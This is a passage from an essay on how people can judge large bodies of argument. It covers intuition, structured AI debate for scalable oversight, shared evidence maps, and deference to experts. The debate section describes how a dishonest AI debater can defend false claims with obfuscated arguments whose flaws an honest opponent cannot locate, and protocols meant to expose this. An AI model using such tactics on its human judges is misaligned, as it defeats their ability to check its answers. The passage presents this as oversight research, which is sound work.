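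The moderate form of the view is about the reflective gut, meaning intuition that takes long thought to form, so a two-minute slideshow about cars doesn't test it. A better example is an epidemiologist who reads a survey and feels that something is wrong with it before she can say what.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory that gives such feelings a role in all reasoning. *Intuitive and reflective inferences* (Mercier and Sperber, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of inference. Someone who sees a friend's face and concludes that she is annoyed makes an intuitive inference, without considering any reason for the conclusion. Reflective inference, or reasoning proper, is about whether a reason supports a conclusion, for example whether a fall in test scores is a good reason to blame the chemical.

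On their account, though, people also judge reasons by intuition. Suppose a reader sees the lost teachers as a good reason to doubt the survey. If asked why, the reader might say that an alternative explanation weakens a case. But then the reader must see that the lost teachers are an alternative explanation, and that the principle applies here. Each answer can be questioned in turn, so at some point the reader has to find a step convincing without further argument. If this is right, careful conscious reasoning is a series of intuitive judgments about arguments, and it can't fully replace intuition.

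Mercier and Sperber also propose, in *Why do humans reason*, that people evolved to reason mainly so they could argue with each other. They treat solitary reasoning as a byproduct, which Mercier and Sperber (2019) call a derivative use. From this, Mercier (2016) predicts in *The Argumentative Theory* that people will be "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's. The laziness makes sense in a conversation. A man who wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn could try to anticipate all his partner's objections, but it takes less effort to wait and answer the ones she raises.

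Mercier's evidence includes a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people who work alone answer ten cents and then find reasons to support that answer. When people see a good argument for the correct answer, those who were very confident in the wrong one are as likely to change their minds as those who weren't. In group discussions, a single member who has the solution nearly always persuades the others.

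Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues ran the most direct test. Participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and later evaluated what they took to be other people's reasons, though one of the arguments was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument from a few minutes earlier, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong.

These results show that people can recognize a good argument they wouldn't have thought of. But in puzzles with provable answers, one good argument settles the matter. None of the experiments asked anyone to add up forty arguments that each count for a little, so the theory supports implicit judgment of single arguments much better than it supports implicit weighing of many. Mercier also lists as an open question whether people's prior beliefs bias them when they first read an argument.

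He accepts that people often evaluate arguments badly when they have nobody to talk to. A reader who meets a moderately strong argument against a firm belief will think of objections and, with nobody there to answer them, may end up surer of the belief than before. For example, messages in favor of flu vaccination have been largely ineffective, while discussions with experts have increased support for it.

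### How a verdict changes the arguments

Better evidence on combining many arguments comes from the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), they asked people to decide a libel case. An investor had posted a negative message about a software company on an online bulletin board. The share price then collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed about whether the message was true, whether it had caused the collapse, what the investor's motives were, and whether an online board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Each had reasonable arguments on every point.

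Before hearing about the case, participants rated their agreement with similar arguments in unrelated settings. At that stage, a person's view on one point poorly predicted their views on the others. Participants then read the case and gave a verdict. They split between the two sides, but most were confident, and their opinions on the separate points now matched their verdicts. Those who sided with the investor had moved toward thinking that the message was true, that it hadn't caused the collapse, and that the board was like a telephone network. Those who sided with the company had moved the other way. The ratings began to shift before anyone had committed to a final verdict.

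Holyoak and Simon explain this with a network in which every argument and each verdict is a node. Nodes that fit together strengthen each other, and nodes that conflict weaken each other. Someone who finds the message believable will lean a little toward the investor, which will make his motives seem a little better and so strengthen the lean. These influences operate simultaneously until the network settles into a mostly consistent state. A process like this would let a person reach a verdict on a dozen conflicting arguments without holding more than a few in working memory at once.

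This is the most convincing case for the power of implicit weighing, because the participants did decide, apparently without much trouble. But the same process changes the weights of the arguments as it combines them. Suppose six independent arguments favor the claim that the chemical does harm and six count against it, each by 1.5 to 1. They cancel, so the odds are even. If a reader then starts to lean toward harm, the six arguments for harm might feel like 2 to 1 and the six against like only 1.2 to 1. The odds are then more than 21 to 1, and the reader is about 96% sure. A reader who leaned the other way would be equally sure that the chemical is safe.

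Some of this drift may be reasonable, since an investor who wants to warn others is more likely to have told the truth than one who hopes to profit from a crash. But when Holyoak and Simon changed the description of the investor's motives, people also changed their minds about points unrelated to them.

Warnings don't seem to prevent the problem. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe related experiments in which people formed an early verdict and then read later evidence in light of it, even after experimenters told them not to. The effect was twice as large among people about to serve on a real jury as among students. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren attribute this to conscious thought. But people who drift toward a verdict despite a warning presumably don't intend to, so implicit processing seems at least as natural an explanation.

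The drift also makes it harder to tell afterward what a person's judgment was based on. If a reader names the neighboring town's results as the deciding factor, those results may have persuaded the reader, or they may seem important only because they fit the conclusion.

### When a trained judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman documented the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right, and largely agreed. People can trust someone's intuition if the available signs reliably go with certain outcomes and that person has had enough practice with feedback to learn those signs. Chess players and experienced firefighters usually meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead usually don't, because the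 signs are too unreliable for anyone to learn much from them. Kahneman and Klein stress that confidence doesn't show whether someone has this skill, since people can feel just as sure when they have learned nothing.

Most disputed public questions fail the feedback condition. The reader forms a view about the water, but nobody ever tells them whether it was correct. Over a lifetime, someone may form opinions on fifty such controversies and get a clear answer on only a few, usually years later, after forgetting what persuaded them. So the moderate form needs a qualification, because long exposure alone may make a person's judgments quicker and more confident without making them more accurate.

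Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Someone who judges a controversy and then sees like-minded friends agree has a milder version of the same problem, especially if the friends got their opinion from the same person.

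Parts of a controversy may still meet both conditions. An epidemiologist learns over the years which kinds of survey other teams can reproduce, so her feeling that the school survey is unreliable deserves some weight. She gets no such feedback on whether towns are right to replace their pipes, so her feeling about that deserves much less. Even well-trained people should still deliberate. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn list an experiment in which physicians diagnosed complex cases better after conscious thought than after distraction.

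### Whether reflection improves beliefs at all

If much of the weighing is implicit, conscious reflection might do little more than invent explanations for it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defended a similar view in 2012. In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) divides Kornblith's case into two arguments and answers each.

One argument is that people can't reliably improve their beliefs by reflection unless they know why they hold them, and that psychology research shows they often don't. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared a row of stockings and chose those on the far right four times as often as those on the far left. When asked why, they cited the knit and the workmanship.

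The other argument is that reflection rarely changes beliefs for the better. People remember evidence for what they already think, and they examine opposing evidence more harshly. Kornblith concludes that when people reflect, they mostly engage in "self-congratulation" and may become more dogmatic.

Ambardekar answers the argument about self-knowledge with the example of a detective who suspects a butler out of racial prejudice. If the detective asks himself why he suspects the butler, he will come up with respectable reasons and learn nothing. He could instead re-examine what the evidence supports, and he might discover that the butler's employer had planted some of it. He could then correct his mistake without learning that it came from prejudice.

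This seems right, but Holyoak and Simon's results suggest that it's harder than it sounds. A detective who has decided that the butler is guilty will probably weigh the evidence differently when he rereads it. Ambardekar grants for the sake of argument that solitary reflection may often fail in this way. He replies that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone, whereas a person who disagrees raises objections that are hard to dismiss. He claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown that reflecting with others is unreliable. Mercier's evidence strengthens the case for reflecting with others, because groups that discuss a problem often do better than their members do alone.

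Kornblith's critique of reflection gives little support for trusting one's gut, because the biases that reflection fails to correct were already in the intuitive judgment. If reflection is useless, a person with a bad intuition keeps it unless feedback or another person corrects it.

### What the view asks of an assistant

On this view, an AI assistant should try to improve the user's judgment as well as supply arguments, and people train their judgment mostly on concrete cases. To teach someone how far to trust a survey of one town, an assistant could describe twenty old scares about pollutants that later research settled. For each, it would show what people knew at the time, ask the user to guess the outcome, and then reveal it. This would give the user feedback that the current controversy can't provide. Twenty cases would give only a rough feel, and they would help only if the old scares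 resemble the new one.

The assistant should also spread the cases over several days and return to the same kind of mistake in different settings. The failed replications give no reason to expect the breaks themselves to help much, but more time lets the user work through more cases. Just repeating an argument would be a bad kind of exposure, because people can mistake a single source for several.

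Since an early verdict affects everything that comes after it, the assistant could ask the user to rate each argument separately before giving an overall view, and save the ratings. If the user later rates all twelve arguments as more favorable to the same conclusion, despite no new evidence, the assistant can point out the shift, which people would find very hard to detect from memory. With the user's permission, the assistant could also mix some of the user's own arguments in with other people's, as Trouche and colleagues did. It should also raise good objections, because an assistant that agrees with everything leaves the user to reflect alone.

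This kind of training gives the assistant an influence that is hard to detect. If the assistant mostly picked old scares that proved to be false alarms, the user would end up feeling relaxed about the water. A user who suspects that a list of arguments is slanted can look up what it left out, but a trained feeling is much harder to check, because the user may have forgotten the cases behind it and will probably experience it as common sense. Choosing the cases at random from a public list would help, because others could then check whether the list was fair.

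## The view that structure can carry a limited judge through a large argument

The first two views concern what one reader's mind can do with two hundred arguments. Supporters of a third view think a good procedure matters more. People with small working memories can do long multiplication on paper, and a similar procedure might work for arguments. The reader's limits would then apply to each piece of a case, not to the whole.

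AI safety researchers have worked out this view in the most detail. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated to judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one proposed remedy, "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Another is debate, in which two competing AI systems do most of the splitting and a person judges only the point on which the systems finally disagree.

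### One path through the argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching admits that Alaska was not the best answer. The debate therefore follows one path through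 a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints. If both systems play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose a computer model traces the chemical from a factory's drain to the school's taps over nearly two years, in a million one-minute steps. Alice says the water at the school ended up within the legal limit, and Bob says she got the calculation wrong. Checking every step at one second each would take more than eleven days without sleep.

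In the procedure that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice states the concentrations at minute 500,000 as well as at the end. If her final figure is wrong, either her midpoint figure is already wrong or she made a mistake after it. Bob says which half contains the mistake, Alice gives the figures for the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, leaving about a thousand steps after ten rounds and a single step after twenty. The judge then checks whether that minute's concentrations follow from the previous minute's. In total, the judge has seen about twenty midpoint statements and done one small calculation.

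It works well because the model can compute each minute's concentrations from the previous minute's alone. Most arguments have no midpoint that contains everything needed to judge the rest, because later arguments may share sources with earlier ones.

Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealized debate, where both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their only experiment tested a much simpler task, recognizing a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was a simple program, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels. The systems could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and Irving and colleagues stress that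 debate works only if the debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal.

### Who finds the mistake?

All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. The judge can be quite limited, but an honest debater must be able to find the flaw. In the water example, Bob picks the correct half every time because he can run the model himself. If he picked the wrong half even once, he would challenge a correct step and lose, even though Alice's conclusion is false.

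An honest debater with unlimited computing power can always win the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with far more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short.

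### How errors add up

Someone could also decompose a hundred-step argument without opponents, by giving each step to a different person and accepting the conclusion if everyone approves. But if each person is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all hundred judgments are right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366).

It's also hard to tell which judgments are wrong. If one of the hundred steps is false, the judges will almost certainly reject it, but on average they will also reject one of the 99 sound steps. A rejected step is therefore about as likely to be sound as not.

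Giving each step to three people and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03% and raises the chance of getting all hundred steps right to 97%, provided the three make their mistakes independently. They won't if a step is misleading in a way that fools most people.

A procedure that divides an argument among fallible judges should work much better for many independent pieces of evidence than for a long proof, where one false step ruins the conclusion. The case against the chemical might instead consist of twelve independent arguments that each favor harm by 1.5 to 1. If one turns out to be worthless, the odds fall from 130 to 1 to about 86 to 1, and the probability of harm stays near 99%.

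### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the questions were mostly simple but counterintuitive physics puzzles, many from the book *Thinking Physics*. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute, which would expose inconsistent answers.

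They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can say that it has no factor below a certain size and none above that size. At least one of these statements must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would succeed, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, because there the dishonest arguments looked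 like honest ones.

They also describe how a debater can defend an answer that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, asserts it, and argues that it supports the answer. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. Each repetition gives the debater another roughly even chance of reaching a subclaim that is true and will survive any check.

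Suppose a consultant defends the chemical with a thousand-step risk assessment that has a units error in one step. A local doctor has good evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can't find the error. If the judge checks twenty steps at random, the chance of hitting the bad one is 2%. Otherwise the judge sees twenty correct steps, as in a sound assessment. The judge can't solve this by siding with the doctor whenever she insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound assessment.

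Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is either small enough for someone to search through or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Experts are often rightly 90% sure of something for reasons that depend on concepts and intuitions built up over years, and those reasons may look nothing like an argument that a layperson could check step by step. If much of an expert's weighing is implicit, a procedure that accepts only explicit steps will leave out some of what the expert knows.

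### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve this by changing what the critic has to do. Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. In outline:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim.
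2. Alice divides the claim into a few parts, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice scores points if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its parts and she has correctly said whether it is too high or too low. In the last round, his probability is compared with the human judgment instead. The bigger Bob's error, the more points she scores.

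Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She earns almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the mistake. The paper compares this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can see where bugs are likely, and can withhold approval until the programmer supplies enough tests.

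Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average against false claims while using computing power comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can correctly answer every part the debate might reach and her breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion.

A breakdown is ρ-stable if, when each part has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ times ε, however the errors are linked. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, so a 1% error rate per study gives at most a 4% chance of the wrong conclusion. A chain of a hundred steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% error rate per step could make the conclusion wrong every time, if exactly one step failed each time.

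(An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently. Three of the researchers found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it, which is a reminder that even a proof about checking arguments needs checking.)

The protocol has three limitations. A true claim loses if every available argument for it is unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false claim whose arguments are equally unstable. The guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, so he may still lose on a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each part Alice adds to a split, so she can split each claim into only a few parts.

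### How many judgments a person has to make

Two papers from 2026 address how much of a debate the judge needs to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge reads. They imagine a calculation made of simple operations, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob chose, its two inputs and Alice's output. For a million operations, that is 20 bits to identify the operation and three more to check it. Making the calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits. But the debaters are again assumed to be all-powerful, so obfuscated arguments don't arise.

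Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with debaters of limited power and simplify the prover-estimator protocol. After Alice has divided her claim, Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case Alice loses, or picks one part at random for further debate. (For some kinds of argument, he picks certain parts more often than others.)

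They use the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. A randomly chosen paper will expose her about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The number of checks depends much more on how lopsided the evidence is than on how much of it there is:

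| What Alice says | Fewest false parts if her conclusion is false | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps of a chain hold | 1 of 100 | 99 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 14 |
| 90 of 99 papers support the claim | 41 of 90 | 8 |

Often the judge can't assess a paper directly either, so Alice has to divide the claim about that paper as well. Three layers of 99 parts produce 970,299 pieces at the bottom. If Alice claims a two-thirds majority at every layer, a random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 290 paths are enough to catch her with 99% probability. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially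 better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

They and the earlier theorists assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, which may be the biggest gap between the theory and real people. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound pieces. Over 290 paths, an honest Alice would get about three rejections and a dishonest one perhaps seven or eight. The judge could no longer treat one rejection as proof of a lie, and would need many more checks to tell the two apart. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper with an encouraging title, looks at how real judges do.

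### Checking a random sample

An AI assistant could use the sampling idea without a debate. Suppose it tells a user that most studies of the chemical find harm. It could list all 99 studies with its verdict on each, and the user's phone could randomly pick fourteen of the supporting ones for the user to read, so that the assistant doesn't choose which ones the user checks.

The user would still have to trust that the list of studies is complete and that counting studies is a sensible way to settle the matter. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees in advance on the rule for combining the parts. In real controversies people often disagree about that rule, for example about whether one large trial should outweigh ten small surveys. An assistant should therefore state its rule and say how many parts would have to be wrong before its conclusion failed. If it can find only fragile arguments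 for a claim, it should report that and not call the claim false, because some true claims have no robust argument that a layperson could check.

### Maps that other people can reuse

A debate settles one question for one judge, and the next person who asks may have to start again. A shared map of the evidence would preserve the work done by recording each claim, who made it, and what supports or counts against it, so later readers could check parts of the map and add to it.

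In June 2026, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced a competition for AI methods of building such maps. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) offered about $200,000 in prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, with entries due on July 19. Contestants had three test cases. The first was the origin of COVID-19. The second was whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider this question closed, so the difficulty is showing which points their confidence depends on. The third was whether eggs are good to eat, a question vague enough that much of the work is deciding what to ask.

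FLF divides the job into ingestion, structure and assessment. Ingestion turns a mess of documents and videos into separate claims, structure records how the claims bear on each other, and assessment is deciding what to believe.

The main criterion in the *Judging Criteria* was whether an entry would help a thoughtful person reason better about the case, for example by making clear which evidence drives the conclusion. The judges also considered whether the method would work on other subjects and improve with better AI, whether others could inspect it and extend the results, and how well it would handle deliberately misleading sources. They also valued new insight into the problem. To do well, an entry had to be meaningfully better than what an ordinary AI research tool produces on the same question. Entries could be any size, but the judges would read only about ten pages closely, so contestants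 had to say which parts the judges should look at first.

FLF has since published the results. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes one of the winning entries, which received $5,000 in the lowest prize tier. Lewis's website, HowTruthful, gives each statement its own page, with a truth rating from one to five and a short list of pros and cons, each linked to its own page. For the contest, Lewis added AI tools that convert documents and YouTube videos into this format, but left all the ratings to people. The judges disagreed about the interface, though some liked its minimalism. FLF suggested more work on the part of the system that would let many people share their maps.

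Showing only one statement and its immediate reasons at a time suits a reader with limited working memory. But a single rating can leave out important information. For example, three pros may each be rated four out of five even though they all rely on one survey, and the pages that show this may be several clicks apart. An assistant could search the whole map for shared sources and put a warning next to the three ratings.

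The COVID-19 case shows that large disagreements can remain after the arguments have been structured. In the fifteen-hour debate, with $100,000 at stake, Saar Wilf, founder of the company Rootclaim, argued against Peter Miller, and both expert judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals. Rootclaim later complained that the format favored whoever had memorized more facts. Six separate analyses of the same evidence, all using likelihood ratios or similar methods, gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

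Many smaller disagreements can compound into such a gap. Two analysts who differ by a factor of 14 on each of twenty pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, will end up about that far apart. A good map could show them which of the twenty to discuss first, but they would still need a way to decide who is right about each one.

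## The view that people should judge sources rather than arguments

On a fourth view, most people should answer nearly every difficult question by deferring to reliable sources. To defer is to believe something because a source says so, without assessing the arguments. A reader who can't tell which of two analysts is right about a piece of evidence can still ask which is usually right. Instead of reading two hundred arguments about the town's water, the reader should spend the evening finding out who is reliable on water and health, and then believe them.

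The case for deferring to experts is strong when they agree and outsiders can check how their past answers turned out, but much weaker when nobody outside the field can tell good answers from bad ones.

### Why deference can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had never seen the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he says that he could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

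He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose an epidemiologist has studied the chemical for ten years and concludes that it does harm. A reader who knows this has a good reason to believe that *she* has good reasons, even if he can't follow her statistics. If that weren't enough to make his belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each would know a smaller share of the evidence.

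Hardwig doesn't count the reader's reason as evidence about the chemical, because the case against the chemical is no stronger after the reader hears of the researcher's work. This seems wrong in terms of likelihood ratios, since the researcher is more likely to conclude that the chemical does harm if it actually does. But a reader who has already counted her data shouldn't count her opinion as a separate argument.

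Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent around fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Many authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

He concludes that a layperson can raise objections, but only the experts know enough to judge them. If they dismiss an objection that the layperson still finds convincing, he thinks the layperson should accept that it probably fails. The main exception is when the layperson has reason to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, or is protecting colleagues. Such doubts about the person matter less between experts, who can check an argument whoever makes it.

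### Is it worth checking the arguments as well?

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways of dealing with a public controversy: believing what most experts believe, suspending judgment, or assessing the arguments oneself. A person choosing between a measuring device that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time would use the first. Huemer thinks the same reasoning applies when the less reliable device is the person's own judgment.

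Huemer argues that when the experts agree, an amateur has little reason to assess the arguments without deferring to them. An amateur who reaches the experts' conclusion gains nothing over trusting them, one who disagrees is probably mistaken, and one who stays undecided probably misses a chance to believe something true. When the experts are divided despite their training, an amateur is unlikely to do better, so Huemer recommends suspending judgment.

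The obvious reply is that a reader should use both the experts' judgment and his own. Suppose the experts are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the reader is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 56% of the questions, and their shared answer will be right about 86% of the time. When they disagree, the experts will be right about 73% of the time. So the reader should side with the experts every time, and reading the arguments can change only how confident he is. That confidence matters for some decisions, such as when a town would replace its pipes at 86% but not at 73%. However, Huemer worries that people trust their own impressions too much, and a reader who sided with himself in every disagreement would be right only 60% of the time.

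He also raises a puzzle for teachers. Few professors would adopt a student's conclusion on a hard ethical question just because the student had passed a critical thinking course and studied the question carefully. But if critical thinking is that unreliable when the student uses it, it's hard to see why the student should rely on it.

Most philosophers recommend thinking for oneself, so a reader who trusted the experts would reject Huemer's advice. He replies to this objection that he is addressing the experts, who have to judge his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it.

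Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, objects that reasonable trust in authorities already involves critical thinking. This seems right, since the reader has to work out who the experts are, whether they agree, and whether they have a motive to mislead. But that effort goes into judging sources rather than arguments, which is mostly what the fourth view recommends.

Huemer allows some exceptions. Nobody has published expert opinions on most personal decisions, so people have to think those through. People may also do better thinking for themselves if the question is fairly easy and the experts are too biased to have made a serious effort. The mere possibility that experts are biased isn't enough reason to set their opinions aside, because the person judging them may be biased too.

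### Refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes trying to judge a dispute by its arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too.

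He got out of this by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore any further arguments, however good they sounded.

His justification is that false arguments can sound as convincing as true ones, which gives convincingness a likelihood ratio of one. Persuasive chatbots make the policy more attractive. (A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is different, since a false one would almost certainly fail the check.)

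The policy is a little too strict, because the ratio is rarely exactly one. Suppose true theories of ancient history convince such a reader 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, so finding a theory convincing should raise his probability for it from 1% to about 1.5%. He is right to barely change his mind, but he shouldn't rule the theory out entirely, as Alexander says he would.

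The bigger problem is that the policy protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so people there who refuse weird arguments will go on believing in astrology. If everyone refused such arguments, nobody would find out that a basic, widely accepted belief was false. He is glad that some people can still be persuaded, and he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except in unfamiliar fields full of deceptive arguments.

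### Choosing between experts, human or artificial

Deferring is harder when two experts contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five things that could help a novice choose between them: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation among other experts, their interests, and their track records. All five have some counterpart for AI systems, but those counterparts don't work equally well.

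Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can check some of them without already knowing the right answers, because some questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can tell that the car now starts. Once novices have identified a few real experts this way, they can also give some trust to people those experts have trained or recommended.

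Judging a source by its track record works unusually well for AI. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, but testers can put a thousand questions to an assistant in a day. If it gets 80% of them right, its accuracy on questions of that kind is very probably between 77% and 83%. The record can still mislead, because the answers may have been in the assistant's training data, its developer may soon replace it with a new version, or the questions with known answers may be easier than the one the user cares about.

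Agreement between experts, like agreement between arguments, adds little when it all comes from one source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement would add nothing even if each follower agreed with him only 80% of the time, as long as they were just as likely to agree when he was wrong as when he was right. A second expert's agreement counts when that expert could have caught the first one's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or considering objections the first had missed. Goldman therefore wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

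Asking one assistant the same question ten times adds little independent evidence, much like polling a guru's followers. Asking assistants from different companies is better, but they learn from much of the same text and may share some of the same errors. Testers can measure this overlap by taking questions that one assistant got wrong and counting how often another gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the second assistant agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is then only 1.5 times as likely when the first is right as when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the second agreed with wrong answers just 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.

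Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Some of the gap could be due to companies funding studies of their more promising drugs.) An assistant has no salary to protect, but its developer has products to sell and may have trained it to please users. Bias in an assistant is in one respect easier to check than human bias, because testers can swap the developer's name for a competitor's and see whether the answer changes, or ask the same question as a worried parent and as the water company's lawyer. A bias that every assistant shares would be harder to spot, as Goldman says of biases that affect a whole field.

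Of the signs people use to judge human experts, performance in argument is the least reliable when applied to AI. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point and the other often has no reply, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the points. He is much more cautious about treating speed and polish as signs of expertise, because well-coached witnesses have both. A chatbot can produce a quick, fluent reply to almost any objection whether or not it is right, so having a reply is very weak evidence that it is right. Having no reply may also be weak evidence of being wrong, since honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments often couldn't find the flaw in a false argument.

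### Fields without an outside test

Track records help only if outsiders can see how the answers turned out. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) discusses fields where they can't. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it isn't connected to another field that has one, so only experts in the field can recognize other experts.

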